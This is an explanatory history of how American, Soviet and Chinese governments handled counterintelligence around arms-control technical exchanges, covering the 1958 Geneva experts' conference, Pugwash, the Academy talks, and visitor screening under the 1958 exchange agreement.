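# How US-Soviet and US-China technical exchanges on arms control handled counterintelligence

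## What the exchanges were and what each side could lose

From 1958 onward, American scientists met specialists from the Soviet Union, and later from Russia and China, to work out how to verify nuclear arms agreements and keep nuclear weapons safe. They compared seismic records, toured laboratories and test sites, and once pointed radiation detectors at a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser. Each government assumed that the other would use these contacts to spy, so each put them under counterintelligence. Counterintelligence means detecting and preventing espionage by another state, and it includes vetting, briefing, escorting and debriefing the people who meet foreigners.

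A technical exchange is a meeting, visit, joint experiment or project in which specialists of rival states share methods or data. It can run through an official channel, which diplomats call Track 1, where government representatives talk to each other. In Track 2 private experts do the talking and can commit nobody. Track 1.5 mixes officials and private experts in one room. These labels describe a person's authority and tell you little about what the person knows. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts how Harold Agnew toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as, in Agnew's words, a private citizen. Agnew had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1979. (Hecker ran it himself from 1986 to 1997.)

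### Why the specialists had to meet

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The cap could bind them only if each side could measure the yield (the energy released) of the other's tests. A seismograph abroad records the wave from a test, and the size of that wave depends on the yield, the rock around the bomb and the ground the wave crosses. The same test looks bigger from abroad in ground that carries waves well than in ground that absorbs them. A seismologist who misjudges the geology will also misjudge the yield, and may accuse a government of cheating when it has complied.

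The testing state can fix this by disclosing its geology or by letting foreigners measure an explosion up close. Either step also helps the foreigners work out the yields of that state's earlier weapons. Verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement, very often requires data that an intelligence service wants anyway.

The host also wants proof that the measuring instrument will record only the agreed quantity, while the inspector wants proof that nobody has rigged it to give a falsely reassuring result. Neither side accepts the other's assurances, so their engineers have to open the instrument together and argue over its parts.

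### How a secret gets out

The oldest fear is that a foreign service will recruit an employee to pass it documents or knowledge. Soviet intelligence got key weapons information out of Los Alamos in the 1940s, according to *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997), a report on the Department of Energy's (DOE's) laboratories by GAO, then the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Counterintelligence officers told the auditors that even short access lets a foreign service identify targets, and that repeated contact builds relationships it can exploit later. The Cox Committee of the US House of Representatives alleged that the presence of Chinese weapons scientists at American laboratories helped China target their American colleagues, according to a passage at the USC US-China Institute. It is hard for an outsider to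 judge how often such recruitment happened, because GAO could not publish details of the cases from the 1980s and 1990s on which it was briefed, and the FBI declined to give it specifics.

Elicitation can draw information from people who have no intention of betraying their country. NCIS, the US Navy's investigative service, defines it as using ordinary conversation to extract targeted information while hiding the purpose, and notes that it exploits people's wish to be friendly, helpful or knowledgeable. The Pentagon's security agency, DCSA (2021), adds that elicitors often prefer to work away from the office, where people relax and may drink, and that elicitation can be hard to tell from a friendly chat. This is difficult for scientists, because asking colleagues probing questions is part of their work. Agnew's Chinese hosts asked him many questions about Los Alamos. He said he told them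 very little, but his own account is the only evidence for that.

A visitor can also learn things by looking around. GAO found that one American laboratory had left six boxes marked "sensitive material" in a hallway open to foreign visitors. A department had mailed a newsletter containing classified information to 24 people without clearances, 11 of them foreign visitors. In a security exercise, testers without badges carried a complete computer system out of a building that foreigners used, and the employee who saw them did not object.

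Inference from a measurement is a subtler risk, because the visitor may take away nothing classified. At Lop Nur, Agnew picked up some drill cores with his hosts' permission and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. Such samples reveal very little until analysts combine them with years of seismic records. Yanliang Pan, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), says that what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the Chinese tunnels later let the United States estimate the yields of China's weapons more precisely.

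The same problem is more serious when an instrument records too much. A gamma-ray detector used to confirm that a warhead contains plutonium normally records a whole spectrum, from which a weapons designer can work out the plutonium's isotopic make-up and something about the material around it. Engineers developed anti-intrusiveness devices, which stop an instrument from recording more than the agreed quantity, and information barriers, which measure a secret object and display only an agreed yes or no.

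A host can also use any of these routes to pass false information. A host who knows what the visitors hope to learn can mention a wrong figure over dinner, or offer them an unrepresentative explosion for calibrating their instruments. Commentary on the Cox report at the USC US-China Institute includes both the accusation that Chinese scientists misled Americans about their aims and technical progress and the laboratories' claim that both sides gained. A host may also be hiding a violation. Managed access, the inspection rules that let a host cover or withhold what the agreement does not concern, makes this somewhat easier, because a tarpaulin over a legitimate secret looks the same as one over a forbidden missile. Protection against spying tends to make visitors somewhat less confident in what they saw.

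### What a counterintelligence service does

American practice is well documented, at least for the Department of Energy. Before some visitors arrive, the department requests an indices check, a search of US intelligence and police files for the person's name. A counterintelligence officer also briefs the host, the employee responsible for the visitor on site, in advance. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Support to Hosting Foreign Visitors*, an undated fact sheet for employees, says the briefing covers how the visitor's country collects information, what the office knows of earlier visits from there, and which technologies on the site that country's intelligence services want. The host decides which areas to close to the visitor.

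During the visit the host compares identity papers with the original request and turns away late additions to the delegation. The host needs enough escorts to cover every group if the delegation splits up. Most of the tricks on the department's list are social. A visitor may wander off and take offence when someone stops him, ask about things outside the approved agenda, or propose a "commercial" discussion after the government has refused to sponsor the visit. These moves embarrass the host, who may then say more than he should to smooth things over. Hosts should therefore treat the visitor's indignation as a collection technique, and ask him to leave if he will not follow the rules. The same fact sheet grants that most visitors come only to collaborate, so hosts will sometimes apply this advice to someone who got lost.

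Afterwards the officer debriefs the host and uses the answers to prepare the next briefing. The Department of Energy's travel rules require the same two interviews for employees who travel to sensitive countries. A debriefing can collect intelligence as well as protect secrets, since an American back from a Chinese test tunnel is both a source on China and a possible leak. Some travellers already had intelligence ties before they left. Hecker writes that three of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur in June 1990 had ties to intelligence analysis, and that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists.

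Counterintelligence officers at the Department of Energy mostly advise. In 1997, according to GAO, they had no authority to approve or refuse a visitor and did no surveillance, but passed suspicious cases to the FBI. The headquarters division had only seven department employees and seven contract staff to oversee the laboratories' own programmes, at a time when the three weapons laboratories received about 7,000 foreign visits a year. The officers' role is still advisory under a February 2026 order (Department of Energy, 2026). If the senior counterintelligence officer and local managers disagree about a visitor, the dispute goes to the head of the responsible part of the department. Congress has since removed the department's discretion in some cases. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) cites a statutory ban on admitting citizens or agents of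 "Covered Foreign Nations" to specified facilities.

### Information classified from its creation

Specialists call American nuclear weapons information "born classified" because it is secret from the moment someone originates it, even if that person never worked for the government. Most other American secrets become secret only when an official decides that they should be. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the rule to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category named Restricted Data. Any information that meets the legal definition belongs to the category automatically, and officials can only remove it. The 1954 version of the Act, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material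 to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified.

The 1946 Act was narrower in its first draft, which left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". But legislators could not find a workable line between the two, and news of Soviet atomic espionage early that year strengthened the case for tight control. Physicists had already faced the same problem in 1940, when American scientists held back a paper on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, a measurement that showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same thing, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently had they seen the American figure, which any physics journal would normally have printed.

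Under this rule, an American who works out a new point of weapon design on a blackboard in front of a Chinese colleague has disclosed Restricted Data, even though no document ever contained it. A detector reading that revealed an American warhead's design would likewise fall under the rule as soon as the detector recorded it, and an inspector from a rival state could not lawfully see it unless the government first released it. The rule does not cover the laboratories' unclassified work, but much of their unclassified work with lasers and computers is still useful to a bomb designer. The Department of Energy therefore keeps a "sensitive subjects list" of unclassified topics that need review before anyone discusses them with foreigners. Its *Counterintelligence Program* (2004) likewise put unclassified and proprietary information under protection along with classified information.

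### Which side had more to lose

A closed state has the most to lose by letting foreigners in. The Soviet Union kept whole cities off its maps, so a visitor to one of its test sites could learn things that were available in no other way, and Soviet negotiators for decades denounced inspection as licensed espionage. The United States published much of what a Soviet visitor might have noticed in passing. Its main risk was that scientists who knew secrets would reveal them, either while abroad or to the thousands of foreign guests who came to work beside them. Almost 30 percent of visitors to the weapons laboratories in the mid-1990s came from countries that DOE regarded as sensitive, and GAO reports an estimate that over a quarter of all foreign visitors stayed longer than 30 days. Tight controls also do more harm to an open state, because its laboratories want foreign guests for their skills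 and lose their scientific work by shutting them out.

China doesn't fit this pattern well. It was at least as closed as the Soviet Union, yet it showed Americans its test site, while the Department of Energy refused when Chinese weapons officials asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return. Hecker attributes China's openness to Deng Xiaoping's policy of learning from abroad. That seems plausible, since a country that is behind may accept some exposure in order to catch up, but Hecker helped build the cooperation and is not a neutral witness. The US government apparently never settled whether either side gained more from the exchanges. According to the Cox report commentary at the USC US-China Institute, the government had made no definite assessment of their risks against their benefits.

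### Chronology

Hecker gives the dates of the visits between American and Chinese weapons scientists, and the Congressional Research Service (2000) gives the dates of the two American findings of 1999.

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| July–August 1958 | Western and Soviet-bloc experts meet in Geneva to study how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban |
| July 1978 | A Chinese scientific delegation visits Los Alamos |
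| 1981 | A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences begins arms control talks with the Soviet Academy |
| 1982 | Harold Agnew visits the Lop Nur test site |
| July 1986 | American scientists, working through a private group, install seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan |
| December 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with on-site inspection |
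| August–September 1988 | American and Soviet teams measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites |
| July 1989 | American scientists measure radiation from a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea |
| June 1990 | A Los Alamos group tours Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites |
| 1992 | American and Russian weapons laboratories begin direct cooperation |
| February 1994 | Visitors from China's weapons programme tour the three American weapons laboratories |
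| 1996 | The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency start work on verifying secret weapon components |
| April 1999 | The US intelligence community reports that China obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage |
| May 1999 | The Cox Committee publishes its report |
| September 2026 | The United States and China announce a dialogue on artificial intelligence |

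## Choosing who talks: government experts, academies and private scientists

The US government could choose the experts it sent to a meeting, tell them what to say and question them when they came home. It had less control over people sent by an academy of sciences, and very little over those who accepted private invitations. The Soviet Union and later China controlled their delegates closely in every channel, so an American who attended privately usually met someone acting under instructions.

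| | Geneva experts, 1958 | Pugwash, from 1957 | Academy talks, from 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the Americans | White House and State Department officials | Fellow scientists | The US National Academy of Sciences |
| Who chose the other side | The Soviet government | The Communist Party leadership | The Soviet Academy of Sciences; in China, a defence commission |
| Who briefed the Americans | The government, throughout | The State Department, discreetly | The State Department, before a trip |
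| What the Americans could say | Agreed positions and released data | Anything unclassified, often in public | Anything unclassified, in private |

### Government experts in Geneva

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent delegations alongside the Soviet one, but their members only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently written for them. Herbert Scoville, then the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, gave that detail in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference for American intelligence officers.

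He also helped choose the American chairman. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a planning meeting, he suggested the physicist Hans Bethe and James Fisk, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme. Philip Farley of the State Department wanted no "extremists" on the test-ban question. Farley thought a known supporter of a ban would be the safest choice politically, because if the talks failed, Moscow could not claim that Washington had picked a man to wreck them. Fisk became chairman, and his colleagues included Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a ban, and Robert Bacher, who moderately favoured one. *Time* reported that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, named an eight-man delegation in a diplomatic note.

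In another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Fisk asked Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to send Moscow an outline of the American topics in advance so that the Soviet experts would come similarly prepared.

These Americans had worked on nuclear weapons or advised on them for years, so the security risk was that they might reveal secrets. Fisk asked the AEC to release information on test detection in case he needed it in the talks. The Defense Department was worried about releasing anything. Under one proposal, the delegation would discuss a sensitive subject only as far as the Soviets had already raised it. The commissioners also considered stationing someone in Geneva with the power to declassify information on the spot. Fisk wanted similar freedom to discuss the physics of Argus, a secret plan to explode small bombs at very high altitude that summer, if the Soviets seemed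 to know about it. A rule like this limits how much a delegation reveals, although an attentive listener may also learn something from when the delegation stops talking.

The most important release was seismic data from Rainier, an underground test in Nevada in September 1957. Scoville thought the Soviet delegates had little experience in telling explosions from earthquakes and were arguing from simplified theory, and the Rainier data gradually convinced them that the problem was hard. Earlier, three Western scientists had worked overnight through more than 200 observations of past tests and shown that listening posts could detect explosions only at much shorter distances than the Soviets had calculated. The Soviets accepted the Western draft with small changes, and they also learned something about how well the West had been monitoring tests.

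A badly chosen example could do harm without revealing any secret. One American said that engineers had shielded out the radio signal from a shallow underground explosion. When the Soviets asked how shallow, he had to admit that it was under 75 feet of earth. They were delighted and never fully accepted that shielding was feasible, even after the Americans produced better evidence.

The experts agreed on four methods of detection: sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio signals. The size of the network depended on underground tests, which can be detected from a distance only by their seismic waves, and these resemble the waves from an earthquake. To detect explosions down to one kiloton, the Western side first wanted about 650 control posts and the Soviets offered 100. The two sides then raised the threshold to five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 posts on land by Western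 criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. The Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the talks ended. About ten ships would fill gaps in the oceans. Some 15 to 20 posts would be on Soviet territory, each with 30 or more staff. Even this network would leave 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

Scoville also treated the conference as a source of intelligence. The Soviets insisted on putting all four methods at every land station, which the Western side found awkward, and he inferred that they very likely ran their own stations that way. He could reach that conclusion without any Soviet delegate disclosing it. Before the conference, many of the American delegates had suspected Moscow of wanting a ban under which it could test in secret. Scoville left believing that the Soviet Union would openly abandon an agreement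 before it risked being caught cheating. His judgement on this point holds up rather well, since the Soviets announced that they would resume testing before they did so in September 1961.

Within five months, the agreed report was in doubt. In October 1958 the United States carried out another series of tests in Nevada, Hardtack II, and the Air Force's detection service concluded from the seismic records that the experts' findings on underground tests needed substantial revision. On 5 January 1959 the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) published a statement based on a review by a panel of seismologists. Diplomats had by then spent two months negotiating a treaty based on the old figures, and the Soviet side at first refused to discuss the new ones. It must have looked to Soviet officials as though the Americans had found a scientific reason to ask for more foreigners on Soviet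 soil.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a particle physicist who led the American team in technical talks on detecting tests in space in 1959, concluded that separating science from politics had failed. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, a history of American and Chinese scientists' arms control talks, quotes him as saying that whenever the two sides disagreed on a technical point, the Soviets thought verification would be easier than the Americans did, and each side's answer suited its own government. Scoville's account partly supports him, but it also includes cases in which Soviet experts changed their position because of data.

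### Inspection as espionage

The Soviet charge that inspection was licensed espionage suited Moscow's bargaining position, but the Soviet negotiators also had reason to be suspicious. American U-2 spy planes had been crossing Soviet territory since 1956. At Geneva the Western side wanted aircraft to collect radioactive debris, and privately assured the Soviets that it did not want unrestricted overflight. The Soviets held out for several weeks, then accepted sampling flights over their territory in their own aircraft, on predetermined routes, with foreign observers on board. They were just as wary of a Western proposal to detect high-altitude explosions by radio, probably because the same equipment could collect other signals.

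The Americans were suspicious too. After the conference, the Soviet government argued that no agreement on inspection was needed first, because the experts had found monitoring feasible. As proof, it cited 32 American tests in the Pacific that it had detected between late April and 26 July 1958, more than Washington had announced. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the list's accuracy was said to worry the Pentagon, because it could mean that the Soviets had either an effective detection network or a well-placed spy.

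Even an official with full authority can do damage by mentioning a number in conversation. By 1962 the dispute was over how many inspections a year each side would allow. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December offering two or three. He said that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that two to four would be enough, but Dean remembered saying eight to ten. Washington later came down to seven, while Khrushchev stayed at three, apparently feeling that the Americans had misled him.

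It is worth working out what the extra four inspections would have bought. Suppose that 20 ambiguous seismic events occur on Soviet territory in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random. With three inspections, the chance of visiting at least one real test site is

1 − C(15,3)/C(20,3) ≈ 60 percent,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of n. With seven inspections it rises to about 92 percent. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, since they would have intelligence to guide them. But they might also stand on the right spot and find nothing. The debris from a deep explosion stays underground, and Scoville thought that proof might require drilling many hundreds of feet. A Soviet counterintelligence officer would have seen four more trips a year by foreigners to places of their own choosing, possibly with a CIA list in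 hand.

The two governments never resolved their disagreement. Their treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests.

### Private scientists: Pugwash

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the estate of the American industrialist Cyrus Eaton, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Later conferences kept the name Pugwash. The American organisers of this unofficial, or Track 2, channel hoped that scientists could set national loyalties aside.

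In *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020), the historian Fabian Lüscher studies the Soviet group using its own archive. The Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the four Soviet delegates for the first meeting. Three were scientists, led by Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and senior official of the Soviet Academy. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

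For the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, the delegates carried twelve pages of directives telling them to press for a ban on nuclear tests, bring up Sputnik, and argue that radiation from weapons was dangerous but radiation from peaceful reactors was not. Later that year, at Kitzbühel in Austria, they were told, among other things, to get the participants to condemn American and British intervention in the Middle East.

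The Soviet delegates reported home after the meetings. Topchiev gave the Academy's leadership a full account of the first one within about a month. After the Moscow conference of 1960, the participants issued a public statement describing a cordial and constructive atmosphere, but the Soviet delegates wrote in their internal report that the Americans had picked fights from the start, and that the biochemist Paul Doty had done so repeatedly. These reports are good evidence of what the Party wanted to read, but somewhat weaker evidence of what happened, because the delegates needed to look loyal if they wanted to travel again. Lüscher notes that little evidence survives about the informal conversations, where delegates could most easily have departed from their instructions.

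Topchiev had some discretion. In 1959 the American physicist Leo Szilard sent him a paper for Khrushchev that defended a balance of nuclear terror, contrary to the Soviet policy of complete disarmament. Topchiev passed it to the Central Committee with a sharp summary. He advised against printing it because that would require a rebuttal, which would spoil relations with Szilard, a useful contact. Western scientists who hoped to reach the Kremlin through Pugwash depended on intermediaries who made such choices.

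On the American side, Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born biophysicist, arranged most of the early participation, and the physicist Bernard Feld took over much of that work in the 1960s. No official approved the list of participants. Those who reported to the government mostly did so voluntarily. Jerome Wiesner, an electronics expert from MIT, went straight from Lac Beauport to PSAC and the President and told them that a test ban would not endanger American security. After the Moscow meeting, he briefed the State Department on Soviet interest in a ban. By 1965 British diplomats had learned that the department briefed American participants "discreetly" but sent no official, so that it could disown a conference that went badly.

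#### How strong the espionage claims are

The staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, chaired by Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, attacked the conferences in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash conferences* (1961), a 139-page analysis. The staff argued that Soviet delegates were bound by dogma and came to serve Soviet policy, and that Western scientists were no match for them. The historian Paul Rubinson, in Kraft and Sachse's volume, faults the analysis for relying on favourable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing papers. Yet Soviet archives have since confirmed much of what it alleged about the control of Soviet delegates, though it offered little evidence that the Americans were dupes. The subcommittee returned to the subject in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964).

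During the 1963 Senate hearings on the test ban treaty, conservative senators accused Soviet scientists of having lied to Wiesner in Moscow while their government planned new tests. The Soviet tests of 1961 make it fair to ask whether they lied, but it is much less clear that the scientists knew of any such plan, since a government that wants to deceive through an unofficial channel does best to send people who believe what they are saying.

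The claim that the KGB had a man at the meetings is well supported, since Lüscher and earlier historians agree on Pavlichenko's role. There is only weak support for the larger claim that the KGB or the Party steered Pugwash's conclusions. Soviet policy and Pugwash statements often matched, but a Western scientist could want a test ban or oppose the Vietnam War without Moscow's influence. In 1968 Doty wrote a paper for Pugwash that attacked both the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. A more modest claim, that Soviet delegates influenced the wording of some statements, is believable. The physicist Alvin Weinberg complained that the Russians had relentlessly pushed their own wording at one conference, and people who arrive with a prepared text and a duty to defend it will probably get some of it adopted.

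Evidence of CIA involvement in Pugwash is thin. Eaton wrote in 1966 that anti-communist scientists, some of them associated with the CIA, were gaining influence at every conference. Feld thought this absurd, and Eaton had a grievance. The organisers had been trying to keep him at a distance because of his friendship with Khrushchev, and had declined even his secretarial help for the Moscow conference, according to FAS. The FBI had files on Szilard and on Linus Pauling, the chemist and peace campaigner, but it had opened them years before Pugwash existed, so they show suspicion of the men rather than surveillance of the conferences. Evidence of ordinary government interest is firmer. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked who the American delegates were and whether Washington planned to plant official views at the next meeting.

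Suspicion of Soviet influence did some damage, whether or not it was justified. In 1964 a conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, issued a press release that mentioned one working group's unanimous opposition to an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, told Feld that the meeting had endorsed Soviet policy one-sidedly. Scoville, by then at the US arms control agency, agreed that such statements made the conferences less useful. President Johnson stopped sending his greetings. At the next conference, in Venice, Feld felt that Washington was testing the group and took a more official line than he would have liked. Thompson was still unhappy.

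### Academies: CISAC and its partners

The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980, and it soon began meeting a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy. Its founders avoided Pugwash's trouble with public statements by issuing none. Panofsky, who chaired the committee, explained the rules to Chinese weapons scientists in Beijing in May 1988, and Wang reconstructs the meeting from his diary and a transcript. The talks were private, without communiqués, joint statements or public reports. The committee told the US government about its plans and proceedings. Private foundations and general funds paid for it. Panofsky wanted people to solve problems together without negotiating, and contrasted this with groups such as Pugwash that also tried to influence public opinion. Because the talks were private, outsiders can hardly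 check what they achieved.

The committee's members would have worried a counterintelligence officer because they knew a great deal that a foreign intelligence service would want. Lew Allen had been chief of staff of the Air Force and, before that, director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Michael May had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Richard Garwin had helped turn the hydrogen bomb into a usable weapon. But they had also spent decades learning what they must not say, which academics without clearances had never had to do.

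When the Americans first approached the Chinese Academy of Sciences, its leaders answered that a civilian institution was the wrong partner for arms control talks. Panofsky was advising China on a particle accelerator in Beijing, and he used one of his trips to discuss arms control as well. This was roughly the opposite of the approach advised by the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia, who favoured keeping scientific and official visits apart. Panofsky met about 30 people, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and brought an American undergraduate from Nanjing University to take notes. In his diary he called the guest list "somewhat frightening". The Chinese American physicist T. D. Lee then arranged a lunch with Zhu Guangya, a senior official of China's defence science commission and the technical leader of its bomb project, who had stayed away from the meeting.

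Both sides prepared for the first formal session, in October 1988. During a day of preparation in Washington, State Department officials briefed the American delegation on how China made security policy. In Beijing the US ambassador, Winston Lord, warned Panofsky that the Chinese might fill the time with prepared papers to avoid discussion, and advised him to chair the session so as to prevent this.

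Chinese control was much tighter. Hu Side, a weapons scientist who spoke for the Chinese group, recalled in 2012 that Zhu had first obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. Zhu did not attend the talks, but the Chinese delegates reported to him every night, and he suggested which questions to ask and which opinions to express the next day. When Panofsky began telling him about the discussions at the closing banquet, Zhu showed no interest in the details, presumably because he had heard them already. A question that sounded like one scientist's curiosity may therefore have been asked on behalf of the whole weapons programme. Such direction is not necessarily sinister, since American negotiators also cable home for instructions.

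The Americans also learned from the Chinese. Hu argued at the session that a ten-kiloton limit on tests would have little military meaning, because the main difficulty is the "primary", the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb, and the primary's yield is usually below ten kilotons. May wrote down the remark, which explained China's position well. An American analyst could also take it as a hint about which problems still occupied Chinese designers.

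In 1991, after a break following the killings around Tiananmen Square, the Chinese set up a permanent counterpart, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, with Zhu as chairman. It worked first under the defence commission and later under a nominally private peace association. All its members were government employees, and Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations for Chinese arms control research. Panofsky had told the Chinese that this difference between the two sides would not matter as long as each could brief its government afterwards. It seems to have mattered less than one would expect, since the talks continued under two later chairmen and after the espionage scandal of 1999.

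The two groups usually kept their work private, but in 2008 they published an English-Chinese and Chinese-English glossary of nuclear security terms. A glossary suits this channel because the participants can agree on what a word means in both languages without committing either government to a policy, and they can make the result public. It also helps later negotiators avoid disputes caused only by translation.

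### Whether unofficial talks changed Soviet policy

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists in these cross-border networks influenced Soviet decisions. His argument depends partly on the fact that only a handful of people made Soviet policy. Outsiders had great trouble reaching them, but an idea that got through could become policy quickly. Wang summarises the finding more cautiously, saying that such groups had influence in the 1980s especially when conditions at home and abroad favoured them.

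There is good evidence for the first step, getting a private scientist's idea to Soviet leaders. At Lac Beauport in 1958, Szilard proposed unofficial talks between small groups of American and Soviet scientists. The idea reached Khrushchev within months. Topchiev took it to him in June, with the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme and the minister responsible for the programme, and the Party leadership approved it on 17 June. The meeting took place in Moscow in late 1960 and became a regular Soviet-American study group on disarmament.

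It is harder to show that such ideas changed policy. Panofsky's best example was missile defence. Soviet officials had long held that arms control should cover only offensive weapons. Panofsky credited a group led by Doty with helping to persuade them that defences drive the other side to build more missiles, and in 1972 Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences. The treaty fits his account, but Soviet leaders could also have concluded on their own that a race in missile defence against the richer United States would go badly. Panofsky had also spent much of his life on such talks, which may have led him to overrate their influence. A more visible case is a private American group's seismic project near the Soviet test site in 1986, though by then Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons for opening up.

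Critics who emphasise material causes say that economic decline and American military pressure would have pushed Soviet policy the same way without the scientists. They have a point about timing, because scientists had been making many of the same arguments since the 1950s and succeeded mainly when leaders already wanted a deal. The 1963 treaty fits this pattern. Wang reports broad agreement among historians that Kennedy and Khrushchev made it possible by rethinking the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while scientists clarified what each side could monitor. Six years of Pugwash meetings also failed to raise the Soviet offer above three inspections. On the whole, Evangelista seems right that Soviet scientists were more than mouthpieces and brought foreign ideas to their leaders. The stronger claim that these ideas changed decisions is plausible for missile defence but unproven for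 most other issues.

The Chinese evidence is similar but thinner, because the archives are mostly closed. Panofsky believed that CISAC helped persuade China to give up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had defended them in the talks, did change his mind, but he attributed this to the pollution they would cause, not to Panofsky. Garwin counted China's signature of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests among the achievements of the talks. Zhu's group also followed the international negotiations closely, and when the United States proposed a complete test ban in 1992, the group persuaded the Chinese government to speed up testing so that China could finish its neutron bomb and some smaller warheads in time. China announced its testing moratorium on 29 July 1996, within hours of its last test.

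## Screening visitors and limiting what they may discuss

Many more scientists traveled between the rival states for ordinary research than for arms control meetings. They came to study subjects such as influenza or solid state physics, often for a month. Each host government had to decide which visitors to admit, what to show them and what its own scientists could tell them.

### The 1958 exchange agreement

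On 27 January 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. Reinhardt and Nemudrov (2023), in *Lacy—Zarubin Agreement of 1958*, trace Soviet-American science diplomacy to this agreement. William Lacy, who handled East-West exchanges for the Secretary of State, signed for the United States, and Ambassador Georgy Zarubin for the Soviet Union. Diplomats renegotiated the terms about every two years. The first renewal, in November 1959, brought considerably more industrial and technical delegations and a separate memorandum on atomic energy, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

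The main control was a quota. In July 1959 the two countries' academies of sciences signed their own agreement under the general one. Its text, printed in the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), specified that each academy would send about 20 prominent scientists, at least half of them academy members, to lecture and look at research. Each could also send six people for longer research stays totaling 32 months.

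An annex listed the shorter visits by subject. The Soviet requests included automatic control, gas dynamics and aeroelasticity (how structures bend and vibrate in moving air), which a suspicious American could have linked to a missile programme. But the Soviets also asked to study photosynthesis and the biochemistry of cancer. The American requests included lakes, weather prediction and cosmic rays.

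The sending academy had to give at least three months' notice of what each scientist wanted to study, when he would come, which institutions he hoped to visit and what he would lecture on. The hosts needed this information to arrange the visit, but it also gave their security services three months to check his background and decide which laboratories he would see. Soviet nominees also needed American visas, which gave American agencies a chance to object. These agencies also reviewed the results of the programme through an Interagency Committee on Exchanges, which wrote annual intelligence evaluations.

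Exchanging equal numbers of scientists did not give both countries equal access. The CIA's *Scientific and Cultural Exchange* replies to a critic named Wylie, who thought that Soviet exchange scientists were contributing substantially to Soviet scientific intelligence, especially on new weapons. He also complained that Americans in the Soviet Union faced a language barrier, closed areas and closed laboratories. The paper defends the exchanges but concedes that much of this was true. The public had similar doubts. In a Louis Harris poll of December 1963, 69 percent of Americans approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34 percent favoured exchanging scientists and engineers.

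Washington's best response to Soviet limits on access was to negotiate as a single party. In 1961 the Soviet government set up an institute that invited American institutions to arrange exchanges outside the formal programmes. In 1964 the State Department insisted that every exchange go through the exchange agreements, because separate deals would have destroyed the Americans' negotiating position. Robert Byrnes, a historian who had helped run the American programme, describes this in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. His figures also suggest that political relations affected the exchanges, since the number of travellers rose or fell about two years after relations between the governments changed.

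Complaints about unequal benefits continued after the original agreement lapsed in 1980, following the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. When Reagan and Gorbachev revived it at their Geneva summit, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, responded with *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986).

### How Moscow controlled its travellers

The Soviet government did much of its screening before anyone left the country. Soviet tourists told Americans that the police had investigated them carefully, and scientists with secrets were presumably investigated at least as carefully. Tourists nearly always came in groups of 20 or 30. According to Byrnes, the first Soviet tourist to visit the United States alone came in 1966.

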